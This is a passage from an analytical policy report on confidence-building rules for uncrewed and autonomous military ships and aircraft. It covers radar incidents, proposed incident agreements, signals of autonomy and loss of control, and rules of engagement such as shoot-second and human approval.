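INCSEA bans simulated attacks, but its list of things a ship must not aim doesn't include radar. CUES adds fire-control radar. Unlike a search radar, which sweeps a wide area and illuminates each object only briefly, a fire-control radar holds a narrow beam on one target to measure its position and motion precisely enough to guide a weapon. The target's warning receiver can detect the steady signal, and the crew must then consider that a missile may follow.

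On 6 December 2025, Japan reported that Chinese J-15 fighters from the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* had twice directed radar at Japanese F-15s southeast of Okinawa, the second time intermittently for about half an hour. Nobody fired, and no aircraft was damaged. Tokyo called the radar use dangerous and beyond what safe flight required. China's navy said that Japanese aircraft had repeatedly approached and disrupted its training, and Beijing described using search radar during such flights as normal practice. China also released a recording of one of its ships telling a Japanese ship about the flights. Japan's defence minister acknowledged the call but said that it lacked the necessary details.

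The two accounts differ on what the radar was for, which an observer can't fully establish from the signal. In a similar dispute in 2013, Japan accused a Chinese frigate of aiming fire-control radar at a Japanese destroyer, and China denied it. Searching and fire control have since become harder to tell apart, because many modern radars steer their beams electronically and can search a wide area while tracking dozens of objects within it.

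The pilots of the December aircraft could have chosen to switch a radar mode on or off. An automated ship might track every aircraft within range by default, because its designers want the best possible picture. If it does so every day, a passing pilot can't infer from a steady beam whether an attack is coming. But a pilot who has never met that type of ship, or a drone whose software treats any such beam as hostile, may respond as if an attack were coming. A ban on "aiming" fits this case badly, since nobody has picked out the aircraft as a target.

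A workable rule would have to describe the emission rather than the intention. States might agree that in peacetime an automated system will not hold a radar beam on a foreign craft in a weapon-guidance mode for more than a few seconds unless an officer has authorised it. The other state could record the beam's frequency, strength and duration and present the recording at the next review. But neither side would want to reveal how its receivers recognise particular radars, and a crew that fears a missile attack needs that beam at once. The rule would therefore need an exception for self-defence, which each side would interpret in its own favour. Even so, the rule would stop routine illumination, which would make a steady beam rarer and therefore more informative as a warning.

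### Proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

In the same 2021 report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on INCSEA. It would cover military autonomous systems, chiefly at sea and in the air. They hoped it would make accidental escalation less likely and reduce doubt about how far a machine's actions were intended by a person. Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, took up the idea and put more weight on what happens after an accident. She argued that governments have no established protocol for incidents involving autonomous systems and need one that gives both sides a way to de-escalate. She thought the time was right because the technology was already useful enough to matter and could still be shaped.

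CNAS turned the idea into a staged package in 2024. It widened the scope from autonomous systems to all uncrewed ones, since an opponent can't tell which are autonomous. This avoids arguments about what counts as autonomous, but it leaves no special rules for the machines whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

The United States would begin with a unilateral declaration. In Shugart's version, it would promise to apply CUES and the 2014 and 2015 US–China texts to uncrewed ships and aircraft. Allies and partners that have signed CUES would announce similar measures alongside it. CNAS names nine candidates, including Japan, Australia, Indonesia and Singapore. The United States would state that it could suspend the measures at any time.

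The next step would be small amendments, negotiated through the existing US–China maritime talks, to extend the current texts explicitly to uncrewed craft. Both governments would also say that they were following existing international guidance as far as practicable while waiting for the new maritime and aviation rules. Either government could again suspend the measures.

The fuller agreement would add new obligations:

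- working radio frequencies, where feasible, for contact between crewed and uncrewed craft;
- no blinding of an uncrewed craft's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors, or of its control and communication systems;
- operation of uncrewed aircraft so as to minimise hazards to other aircraft;
- no nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels;
- a right for either side to exempt uncrewed systems from everything except the nuclear ban, for as long as it needs.

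Shugart also wants a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue", and areas where uncrewed systems would operate unarmed. He thinks neither side would accept permanent areas but that either might announce one in a crisis.

The right of exemption makes the package easier to sign but weakens it when it is needed. Under the CNAS plan, either government could suspend nearly all the rules with an announcement, whereas in 1980 American officials refused even to delay a meeting for fear that the Soviets would treat the delay as a breach. An announcement would usefully warn the other side that uncrewed craft might soon behave differently, but it might also look like preparation for an attack and give a nervous government another reason to strike first. Requiring 48 hours' notice, or keeping the rules on collision and communication in force throughout, would reduce that danger, though a government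 that wanted surprise would object to both.

The opening declaration is easier to defend. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. The Breaking Defense article compares this to driving carefully among reckless drivers, which lowers the chance of a crash even if nobody else improves. Shugart acknowledges that China might become more suspicious of rules that Washington had written first. Cautious craft can also encourage others to crowd them, as the fishing vessels around the reef would.

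### The exercise

CNAS tested the package in a 2023 tabletop exercise. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed the exercise with Shugart and ran it. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, and the United States had sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft and were close to war at the start. The participants included current and former officials, military officers, academics and people from AI companies. They split into groups, and each group imagined how the crisis would develop with a different set of measures already in place.

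According to Shugart, the exercise indicated that the measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when governments may want to use uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. Breaking Defense emphasised a more encouraging conclusion, that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China does not. Both conclusions can hold if the rules are effective before a crisis starts.

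The exercise offers weak support for either conclusion. Comparing groups with different rules was a sensible design, but one day's play with a few groups can't separate the effect of the rules from the habits of the people in each group. The scenario also started near the point at which CNAS already expected the measures to fail, so it couldn't test whether they make routine encounters less likely to turn into crises. A better test would give officers a long series of peacetime encounters, some with an ambiguous manoeuvre or a faulty machine, and count how often they reported hostile intent under each set of rules. Evidence on the subject was thin. Founders Pledge, which helped pay for the work, described one participant's remark, perhaps an exaggeration, that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before it.

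### What carries over from INCSEA

INCSEA worked because both navies feared the same accident. Both sides still share that fear where a collision with a machine could set off a war, and CNAS thinks China's interest in "effective control" of a crisis gives it a reason to agree. The shared fear is weaker in everyday encounters. A Soviet captain who cut across an American bow endangered his own crew as well as the American one. When an uncrewed boat does the same to a warship, only the warship's sailors can die, so the boat's owner has less reason to be careful.

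Losses without casualties are easier to ignore. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Moscow took no visible action. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. One of the crew died, and Russia imposed economic sanctions. A government that expects its rival to ignore the loss of an uncrewed craft will feel less pressure to negotiate rules that protect such craft.

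The rules transfer best to AI systems where they cover conduct that both sides can observe. Both sides can record course, distance and radar emissions, so they can check a claim that a boat came within 300 metres without knowing whether software or an officer steered it. The private annual review also transfers, provided that delegations include people who can change the software as well as officers who can change orders.

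The sympathy between professional sailors is harder to reproduce with uncrewed craft. At the 1980 review, the Soviet delegates kept telling the Americans that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan. They were appealing to other sailors, who knew what it was like to handle a ship at close quarters and could recognise poor seamanship without a long argument about intent. The people behind an uncrewed boat may be programmers, contractors or office-based operators who have never been to sea, and the navy may not control all of them. Naming one officer as answerable for each craft would at least give the other side a specific person to complain about, but that officer would not be aboard during an encounter.

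## Signals that show what a machine is and whether it is under control

A named officer ashore can answer a complaint later, but the warship's captain needs information about the boat immediately. It would help him to know who owns it, whether it is armed, how much it decides for itself and whether its operator still controls it. The owner could convey each of these facts with paint, lights or radio, but may prefer not to because they also help an enemy. Even if the owner does convey them, the captain has no particular reason to believe them.

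### What the captain would like to know

Who owns a craft matters most to the captain's government, which has to decide whom to blame. Navies traditionally show ownership with flags and hull numbers. In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre suggest prize law as a model for autonomous craft. Prize law governed the capture of ships in wartime and included rules on their markings. They see a parallel because ships at the time also operated for long periods without orders from home.

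Marks are less reliable on uncrewed craft. CNAS (2024) notes that several countries may buy the same model, and that a company may operate craft for a navy, as Saildrone has done for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects boats with both civil and military uses to become smaller, cheaper and stealthier, and suspects that their poor fit with maritime law could contribute to unpredictable escalation. Marking a boat reveals little except its location, but a government that wants to deny responsibility will leave its boats unmarked. In wartime, a warship may also lawfully fly a false flag until it attacks.

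The captain most needs to know whether a boat is armed, because he has to judge hostile intent. A deck gun is hard to hide, but a clear deck is weak evidence that a boat is unarmed, because Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats that carry explosives inside the hull. Marking boats as unarmed would also show a rival which ones it could safely seize and, by elimination, which ones to destroy first.

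How autonomous an uncrewed boat is affects whether it is worth calling by radio. A remote operator who ignores a call has chosen not to answer, while software may be unable to. But an enemy that knew a boat depended on its operator would also know that jamming might stop it. If the operator has already lost control, everyone nearby needs to know, including fishing crews, but announcing this would also reveal to the enemy that its jamming has worked and that it may be able to capture the boat.

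These messages also have to arrive in time. A person with ordinary eyesight can read metre-high letters from about 700 metres at best, and two boats closing at a combined 60 knots cover that distance in 23 seconds. At the same speed, a light visible at two nautical miles gives two minutes' warning, and a radio broadcast that carries ten nautical miles gives ten minutes.

Civil ships already make such broadcasts through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which transmits a vessel's identity, position, course and speed. Aircraft have an equivalent called ADS-B. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up either, which is why warships often switch AIS off. Broadcasting gives away less near the reef, since the southern navy can already see the northern boat on radar. The boat could also use a short-range radio signal or a light to inform the captain without revealing its position to anyone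 far away.

Outsiders can also fake a broadcast. In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port at Odesa. A captain can check a broadcast position against his own radar, but radar would not expose a false statement about weapons or software.

### Signals that civil ships and aircraft already use

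The COLREGS collision rules have a signal for a ship that can't steer or stop normally. The ship shows two red lights, one above the other and visible from all sides, or two black balls by day. Other ships must keep out of its way. The crew can also select a matching status in AIS.

The regulations call such a vessel "not under command" because it can't manoeuvre as the rules require, whether or not anyone is commanding it. A patrol boat that has lost its data link shouldn't show the lights if it can still avoid other traffic. The lights would be misleading on a boat whose software is steering it towards a warship against its owner's wishes, because they are a warning to other ships to stay clear of a drifting vessel, and this boat can manoeuvre and may follow those ships.

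The signal is also easy to misuse. Some ships show the lights while they drift with working engines, waiting for a berth, because other vessels then have to go round them. This misuse doesn't lead to war, but it shows that people who don't qualify for a signal will use it if it benefits them and has no downside for them.

Aviation has visual signals for use when radio fails. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, an intercepting pilot signals "follow me" by flying slightly ahead of the other aircraft, usually on its left, rocking his wings and flashing his lights. The other pilot rocks his own wings and follows. If he can't comply, he switches all his lights on and off at regular intervals, and if he is in distress, he flashes them irregularly.

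A drone could give all of these replies, but it would first have to notice the interceptor. A remote pilot watching a forward camera may not see an aircraft off the left wing, and software would need training to recognise the signal. The "cannot comply" reply would be particularly useful, because it would let a drone answer an order it has no way to carry out.

Transponder codes come closest to a loss-of-control notice. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers radar with a four-digit code, and pilots have long used 7600 for radio failure and 7700 for an emergency. In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link transmits 7400. The operator tells air traffic controllers beforehand what the aircraft will do if this happens, such as circle at a certain point or fly home, so controllers who see the code know what to expect.

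A navy could copy this by announcing that any boat that loses its link will stop, or head for port at five knots. The captain could then compare the boat's behaviour with the announcement. But the rival would learn that it can send the boats home by jamming them, so navies may accept such a rule for routine patrols and drop it in a crisis.

A lost link and a loss of control are different faults. A boat that loses its link and follows its programmed route is doing what its owner intended. It can detect the lost link itself, because messages stop arriving. It is much harder for software to detect that its own decisions are wrong. A classifier that mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker doesn't register a malfunction, and the first person to notice may be an operator who sees the boat turn and can't stop it. The warning may therefore have to come from ashore, either by radio to the warship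 or from one headquarters to another.

### The new code for autonomous ships

Civil rules for crewless ships are still being developed. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The resolution introducing the code says that existing instruments don't fully address the safe operation of such ships, particularly alongside conventional ones. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and, according to IMO (2026), will stay voluntary for at least two years.

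IMO expects to adopt a binding version of its safety code for autonomous ships by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Those dates may slip, as the earlier ones did. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious. It also ran out of time to discuss how governments should collect experience with the voluntary code. The committee will return to that in December 2026.

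The code does not apply to warships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) describes the code as a framework for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, which leaves out small patrol boats. The code also supplements the main treaty on ship safety, the IMO's *Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) Convention*, whose chapter on navigation exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service.

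Navies may still follow the code by choice. The SOLAS navigation chapter encourages exempt ships to comply as closely as they can, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610* (2020) says British policy requires naval auxiliaries to do so. A navy that buys commercial navigation software may also get much of the civil standard built in.

COLREGS have a wider reach. They apply to all vessels on the high seas and let governments add special lights, shapes and whistle signals for warships, according to the text in Rubicon 3 Adventure's *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (IRPCS)*. Lawyers dispute whether an uncrewed craft is a vessel, but a U.S. Naval Institute article argues that it is, because it can carry things across water even with nobody aboard. If so, a navy could add a light for uncrewed boats without waiting for 2032. It would have to choose one that nobody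 could confuse with an existing signal, and publish it so that foreign crews recognise it. Shugart thinks COLREGS themselves need new provisions on lights, shapes, sound and distress signals for such craft, and on the responsibilities of remote operators.

American Bureau of Shipping's *Brief* (2026) reports that the same IMO session also introduced a newer radio data system, VDES, as an alternative to AIS. VDES carries more data than AIS, which could leave room for a control-status message and a digital signature to prove who sent it.

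### Marking the degree of autonomy

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that militaries might mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are. They compare this to a fighter pilot who tips his wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. A marking would be less convincing, because the opponent can see the missiles for himself but would have to trust that the marking matches the software. It is the kind of signal that Jervis considered easy to produce whether or not it is true.

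Horowitz and Scharre raise most of the difficulties themselves. The owner chooses whether to send the signal, so it is believable only if owners have strong reasons to be truthful and few to deceive. Many systems also switch between modes, which a light can show but paint can't. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz obtained permission in California and Nevada for turquoise lights that come on when a car is driving itself. A car maker gains little by lying about this, but a navy might want a remotely piloted boat to look autonomous so that it could later blame the software.

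Levels of autonomy are also vague. No single number can describe a patrol boat that steers itself and classifies other vessels automatically but asks an officer before it fires. The civil definitions don't help much. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft of the IMO code, reports that the code defines autonomous ships by what their systems can do without human help. A ship that someone is steering from an office could meet that definition, so the label wouldn't tell another ship's captain who is steering at that moment.

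People can misunderstand even a truthful mark. Horowitz and Scharre note that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems and caused accidents, and outsiders know far less about those systems. They conclude that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as ambiguity, or more so.

An ambiguous signal can cause escalation, as the earlier example of a shot from an unknown source shows. In that example, the captain's government retaliates if it puts the chance that someone ordered the shot above 80%. If it knows that an autonomous system fired, it puts the chance at 70% and holds back. Now suppose the boat shows a light that means "under human control". The owner means only that a person is steering, while the gun still responds automatically. The government treats the boat like a crewed ship, puts the chance at 96%, and retaliates.

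Horowitz and Scharre offer an alternative, in which states come to associate certain platforms with certain behaviour, just as they know that some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons and others can't. A government could declare that one class of boat never fires without an officer's approval. Rivals couldn't check the software, but over years they could see whether the boats behaved that way. The IMO session's discussion of certificates suggests something similar for civil ships. Some delegations wanted each ship's record to describe what its remote or autonomous controls do and what their limits are, which is more useful than a level of autonomy. A navy is very unlikely to publish the limits of its targeting software, but it could say that a boat has nobody aboard, how to reach the operator and how long a reply normally takes. That would give a captain who meets the boat most of the information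 he can use, and a rival could learn much of it anyway by calling the boat a few times.

### A notice that the operator has lost control

A loss-of-control notice is a standard signal or message that a system is no longer obeying its operator. CNAS recommended one in 2024. If the notice is sent early enough, a captain who encounters the system can turn away before anything happens. A notice sent after the system has fired can still affect whether the captain's government believes the shot was deliberate.

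In the autonomous case of the earlier example, 10,000 encounters produce 450 ordered shots and 190 unordered ones. Treat all the unordered shots as malfunctions. Suppose that a notice follows 80% of them, and that a government which has ordered an attack fakes a notice 5% of the time:

P(ordered | notice) = (450 × 0.05) / (450 × 0.05 + 190 × 0.80) = 22.5 / 174.5 ≈ 13%

P(ordered | silence) = (450 × 0.95) / (450 × 0.95 + 190 × 0.20) = 427.5 / 465.5 ≈ 92%

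The notice lowers the chance from 70% to 13%, and silence raises it to 92%. These figures depend heavily on how often attackers lie.

| Ordered attacks followed by a fake notice | Chance of an order after a notice | Chance of an order after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 92% |
| 34% | 50% | 89% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |

A notice that attackers fake half the time lowers the chance only to 60%. If they fake it as often as real malfunctions produce it, the notice carries no information.

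Introducing the notice also makes silence more dangerous. Without it, the government with the 80% threshold excused every shot from an autonomous system. Now that government retaliates whenever a shot comes without a notice, which covers about 428 of the 450 attacks but also 38 malfunctions. An owner whose transmitter failed along with the rest of the machine would be worse off than if the signal had never existed.

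An 80% success rate may be optimistic, because software detects its own errors poorly. If only 40% of malfunctions led to a notice, a notice that looked genuine would still lower the chance to 23%, while silence would raise it to 79%, just under the threshold. Governments should therefore be slow to treat silence as proof until they know how often the equipment works.

Because an attacker that sends no notice now faces retaliation, it has a good reason to send a false one. The 5% in the first line of the table will rise unless lying leaves the attacker worse off in some way.

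### Making a false notice expensive

Let *g* be what a sender gains when its notice is believed, which is mainly the retaliation it avoids. Sending the notice also has a cost, which may differ between the owner of a faulty boat and a government that ordered the shot. The owner will send it if the cost is below *g*, and the attacker will refrain from faking it if the cost is above *g*. An honest signal needs both:

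cost to the owner of a faulty boat < *g* < cost to an attacker

Sending the notice has to hurt a government planning an attack more than one whose boat fired because of a fault. A fine or a fee wouldn't do this, because both would pay the same. Suppose *g* is 50 for both, in arbitrary units. If the sender must give up the boat that fired, each may lose 10, so both send the notice and the captain learns nothing. If the sender must instead pull all its armed uncrewed boats out of the area for a week, a government on routine patrol might lose 20. One that planned to follow the first shot with an attack might lose 80, because the withdrawal would end its surprise and leave its other forces exposed. Only the government with the faulty boat would then send the notice.

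The withdrawal has to begin at once and where the other side can see it, since an attacker loses nothing today by promising to leave tomorrow. The loss from withdrawing also can't be too great. At a disputed reef, even a week's absence may look like giving up the claim. If that raised the honest owner's loss above 50, the owner would stay silent after a real malfunction, and its rival would take the silence as a sign of an attack.

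A different rule would let others disable any craft whose owner has declared it out of control, without treating this as an attack on the owner. The rule works well when the notice comes before any shot, because a captain who receives it can act without believing it. He can sink the craft or tow it away, so an attacker who sent a false notice to get the craft closer would lose it before using it. The rule wouldn't punish an owner who lied after the craft had fired, because the attack would already have happened.

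The other side could abuse this. A navy could jam a boat until its owner declared it out of control, then take the boat home for study. States could build on the salvage clause of the 2014 US–China memorandum and agree that a notice gives consent to disable a boat but not to keep it. They would also have to prevent forgery, because a rival could broadcast a notice in a boat's name and then sink the boat. A digital signature would help, as would a light on the boat that outsiders can't switch on.

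The law of war already protects some signals from abuse by banning perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that trust. A soldier commits it if he raises a white flag to draw the enemy into the open and then shoots. Camouflage, decoys and false radio traffic remain lawful. Horowitz and Scharre count the ban among self-enforcing rules, because an army that fakes surrender teaches its enemy to ignore surrenders, including real ones.

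A false loss-of-control notice is similar, but the ban on perfidy would probably not cover it today. The ban applies in armed conflict, while the notice matters most before a conflict starts. The ban also concerns only protection that the law already gives, such as that of the wounded or of soldiers who surrender. No law protects an uncrewed boat just because it has malfunctioned, so a fake notice in wartime might count as a lawful trick. The closest rule is in the San Remo Manual, a non-binding 1994 restatement of naval law, which treats an attack under cover of a false distress signal as perfidy. To create a similar rule for the notice, states would have to agree on what protection it brings and say that the ban on abusing it applies in peacetime.

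The self-enforcing part carries over better. A navy with hundreds of uncrewed boats can expect real malfunctions and will want rivals to believe its notices about them. If a rival proves that one notice was fake, perhaps from the logs of a boat it has disabled, it will give later notices little weight. That matters to a government that fires a single shot to test a rival and expects to patrol beside it for years. A week's withdrawal would hardly hurt that government. A government about to start a war doesn't care whether anyone believes its next malfunction notice, but it needs its boats in place and can't easily withdraw them.

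## Rules on when a machine may fire

Markings and notices can help a captain interpret an uncrewed boat, but they don't limit when it can fire. The boat's owner still has to decide what the software may treat as a reason to fire when there is no war and a mistaken shot could start one.

### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Most navies let a crew use force in self-defence against a hostile act, which is an attack already under way, or hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent one. The published part of the 2005 US standing rules of engagement makes self-defence in both cases a commander's duty as well as a right. If time allows, the commander should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw.

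Crews judge an approaching craft's intent from its range, speed, radar beams and radio silence, and from how likely an attack seems that day. US Navy crews made opposite mistakes within fourteen months. In May 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* let an Iraqi aircraft approach, and its two missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending. Software might have avoided that mistake, but it would still have needed an estimate of how likely an attack was, which no sensor can measure.

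Horowitz and Scharre's order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" is hard to program for a similar reason. A rival ship that anchors at the reef challenges the claim without attacking anyone. A programmer could list triggers, such as a gun pointing at the boat from within 500 metres, but the rival would then anchor with its guns covered. The programmer could instead score each warning sign and let the boat fire when the total passes a threshold. The right threshold would change from week to week with the politics, so officers ashore would have to keep updating it. An officer aboard could also think of a milder response, such as blocking the anchorage.

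The programmer also has to decide how sure the boat must be. Let *L* be the loss from waiting when an attack is real, *M* the loss from firing when it isn't, and *p* the chance that it is real. Firing first makes sense only if:

p × L > (1 − p) × M, or p > M / (M + L)

If a destroyer's crew is at risk, and *L* and *M* are both 100, the captain should fire when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If only an uncrewed boat is at risk, and *L* is 1 while *M* is still 100, the threshold rises to 99%. These numbers are illustrative, but evidence at sea seldom supports that much confidence, so an uncrewed boat protecting only itself should hardly ever fire first.

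### Self-defence before a war

The UN Charter lets a state use force without the Security Council's authorisation only in self-defence, "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before it is attacked. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, follows the widely accepted *Caroline* standard, named after a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. The standard permits force when the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

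An honest mistake does not meet that standard. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice put the burden of proof on the state claiming self-defence and treated necessity as a question of fact rather than belief. Leys concludes that a state whose weapon fires at an imaginary attack has broken the law, however reasonable the error. He expects courts to apply this objective test even more readily to machines than to soldiers, because a soldier can be questioned about what they believed but a program can't.

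An attack may also destroy the weapon's own data. Israel's Harpy drone dives into the radar it attacks, so its owner can't prove what the drone detected unless it has already transmitted its data. Leys therefore proposes an "orange box" rule, named after the colour of flight recorders, under which a machine must send its data to a friendly system before it fires in anticipation of an attack.

Leys also raises the possibility that a shot nobody ordered isn't an armed attack, which would leave the victim without a right of self-defence. He relies on the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which counted sending armed bands across a border as an armed attack but not supplying weapons. This argument is weak, because the weapons in that case went to another group's fighters, whereas a patrol boat that fires without orders still belongs to its navy. Leys also cites the court's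 treatment of naval mines, but in *Oil Platforms* the court left open whether mining a single warship could be enough to give the victim a right of self-defence.

His more practical alternative is for states to treat minor attacks by machines like clashes between small border units. A claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia held in 2005 that such clashes weren't armed attacks, even when people died. Under the same rule, the state that owned the machine would be responsible for the damage, but the victim could not lawfully go to war over it. A government that wanted to avoid escalation would welcome that rule. The United States probably wouldn't accept it, because it maintains that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

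The owner could also pay without accepting blame, as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes under the name "war torts". The *Vincennes* case is a precedent. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families without admitting liability.

### Shooting second

Under a shoot-second rule, an autonomous boat may turn away, record what happens and call for help, but it may not fire until someone has fired at it. Leys proposes a strict version for swarms, which can lose a few members and carry on. If a missile is about to destroy 5–10% of a swarm of drones, the drones may dodge it, but they may not fire at it or its launcher until the missile has exploded. The ban on shooting down the missile seems unnecessary, because shooting it down endangers nobody unless it is really a crewed aircraft mistaken for a missile.

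His rule has an exception for threats to human life. This fits the threshold above, but a state could nearly always claim the exception for a drone escorting a crewed ship. A rival would have to guess whether the drone was protecting the ship or only itself.

An observer cannot tell a boat that obeys the rule from one that is waiting for a better shot. However, the rule would defeat a trick that Leys imagines, in which a militant group puts a targeting radar on a school roof to draw an attack by a Harpy. A weapon that waits for actual fire would not attack the radar. But it would also not fire on a crew that rammed it, netted it or towed it away, so the owner has to accept losing some boats without a shot being fired. The owner must also accept that an enemy's first shot may disable or destroy the boat, so that it records nothing more.

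### A promise to fire back

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could announce that its autonomous vessels will return fire if fired upon. If every navy did the same and none fired first, no exchange of fire would start. They compare the announcement to telling other drivers which side of the road you will use. The comparison is too hopeful because a driver gains nothing from a head-on crash, while a navy may gain from destroying a boat that cannot fire back.

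Suppose an attacker's first salvo disables the boat with probability *d*. Let *G* be what the attacker gains by removing it, and *C* the cost of the boat's return fire if it survives:

expected result of firing first = d × G − (1 − d) × C

If *G* is 10 and *C* is 40, attacking is worthwhile only when *d* is above 80%. A modern missile might well disable a small boat 90% of the time, so a single boat's promise would not deter the attack. The owner's government might retaliate later, which would add to the attacker's losses, but governments have often not retaliated for the loss of a machine.

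A group of boats is harder to disable, but it has more sensors that can be wrong. A false detection breaks the arrangement even if neither government wants to cheat. In October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Leys recounts that its crew, out of contact with their command for two days, thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, disagreed and refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo. A shoot-second program would have detected explosions near the hull and might have fired.

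Suppose two navies' patrols meet 2,000 times a year, and each boat wrongly registers incoming fire once in 10,000 meetings. If any boat registers incoming fire, its whole group fires, and a salvo has a separate 90% chance of disabling each boat.

| Boats in each patrol | Chance that a salvo disables them all | Expected result of firing first | False detections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | +5.0 | 0.4 |
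| 2 | 81% | +0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 73% | −3.6 | 1.2 |

With three boats, a surprise attack brings no net gain, but the boats also produce more than one false detection a year. Each time, the boat that made the error fires, and the other side correctly detects an attack and fires back. Both sides have followed their programs, and each side's log records that the other fired first.

The navies could require two boats to detect the shot before either returns fire. That would almost eliminate false starts if the boats' errors were independent. If a tenth of the errors came from a shared cause, such as thunder or fishermen using explosives, there would still be about one false start every 25 years. Confirmation also depends on a link between the boats, which an attacker would try to jam first. Mutual promises are therefore most stable when each patrol can survive a first salvo, its boats can check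 one another's detections, and neither side expects to gain much by destroying a few boats.

The declaration must also define "fired upon". A laser that blinds a camera probably shouldn't count, and a shell that lands 200 metres ahead may be only a warning.

### Warning in stages

That last case matters because many navies fire warning shots. If the southern boat fires a burst across the northern boat's bow, and the northern boat treats any gunfire as an attack, two cautious rules lead to an exchange of fire that neither owner intended. States would have to agree on what counts as a warning shot, for instance a single burst well ahead of the bow after a radio call.

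A full sequence might begin with a radio call at 3,000 metres, add lights and a siren at 2,000, and reach a warning burst at 1,000. An approaching crew can notice each step and turn away, and a recording of the sequence would help the crew's government judge the incident later. A boat travelling at 40 knots takes about two minutes to close from 3,000 to 500 metres. A jet flying at 250 metres a second takes ten seconds, so the sequence suits slow vessels much better than aircraft.

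Warnings can also produce misleading evidence. The *Vincennes* sent most of its warnings on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive, so the airliner's intent could not be inferred from its silence. An uncrewed boat may have no radio, and it has no crew to be frightened by warning shots. Software that moves to the next step whenever a warning goes unanswered would treat both the airliner and the boat as increasingly hostile.

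Rivals will quickly learn the distance at which each warning comes, since a few days of harmless approaches would reveal it. An attacker could then wait just outside the last line, ready to cross it at full speed. The owner can vary the distances, but the warnings will then be less familiar to innocent crews. It would also be safer for the boat to end the sequence by withdrawing or calling an officer than by firing automatically, since the software has little more evidence of intent at the last step than at the first.

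### A person's approval

If a person has to approve any first use of force outside war, an autonomous boat can detect a threat, aim and recommend firing, but it can't fire without approval. A rival can't see this rule in operation, but if it believes the rule is followed, a first shot again means that somebody decided to attack. Approval is a weaker safeguard if the officer has only seconds to decide and only the software's label for the target, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003.

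An opponent can exploit the rule by jamming the link, so that the boat can't get approval and has to escape or return fire. An owner may accept this for a patrol boat, but is unlikely to accept it for the defences of a crewed ship facing supersonic missiles. A workable version of the rule would therefore exempt fire at incoming missiles and shells, just as a pause in automatic fire would exempt it.

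The machine also needs current information on whether its country is at war. In January 1815 British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived. An uncrewed submarine could likewise keep fighting after a ceasefire. Leys proposes a "*jus ad bellum* switch", from the Latin term for the law on going to war. A very-low-frequency radio signal carries too little data to steer a submarine but enough to confirm that hostilities continue. If no confirmation arrives within, say, 72 hours, the submarine returns to its peacetime setting and fires only in self-defence.

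That default is sensible in a crisis but a disadvantage in a long war, because an enemy could make the submarines passive by blocking a single signal for three days. Leys accepts this disadvantage, arguing that wrongly holding fire breaks no law, whereas a wrongful attack may restart a war. A navy that expected to lose its transmitters on the first day of a war might set the timer to several weeks, and its rival could not find out.

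### Keeping armed systems out

Under an exclusion zone rule, the boat's navigation software keeps it out of an agreed area, or lets it in only without weapons, so the boat doesn't have to judge intent. Both sides can follow a boat's position on radar. CNAS also thinks that visual inspection can show whether some systems carry weapons, though small craft may escape detection and explosives inside a hull would not be visible.

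Horowitz and Scharre suggest zones in demilitarised areas, near airliners' routes and where territorial claims overlap. They acknowledge that overlapping claims are the hardest case, because a government that withdraws its boats may appear to concede the territory. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty addresses this problem. It bans military activity on the continent and states that nothing done under the treaty strengthens or weakens anyone's claim. A zone around the reef could include the same clause, although the Antarctic claimants, unlike those at the reef, did not have fleets within a day's sailing.

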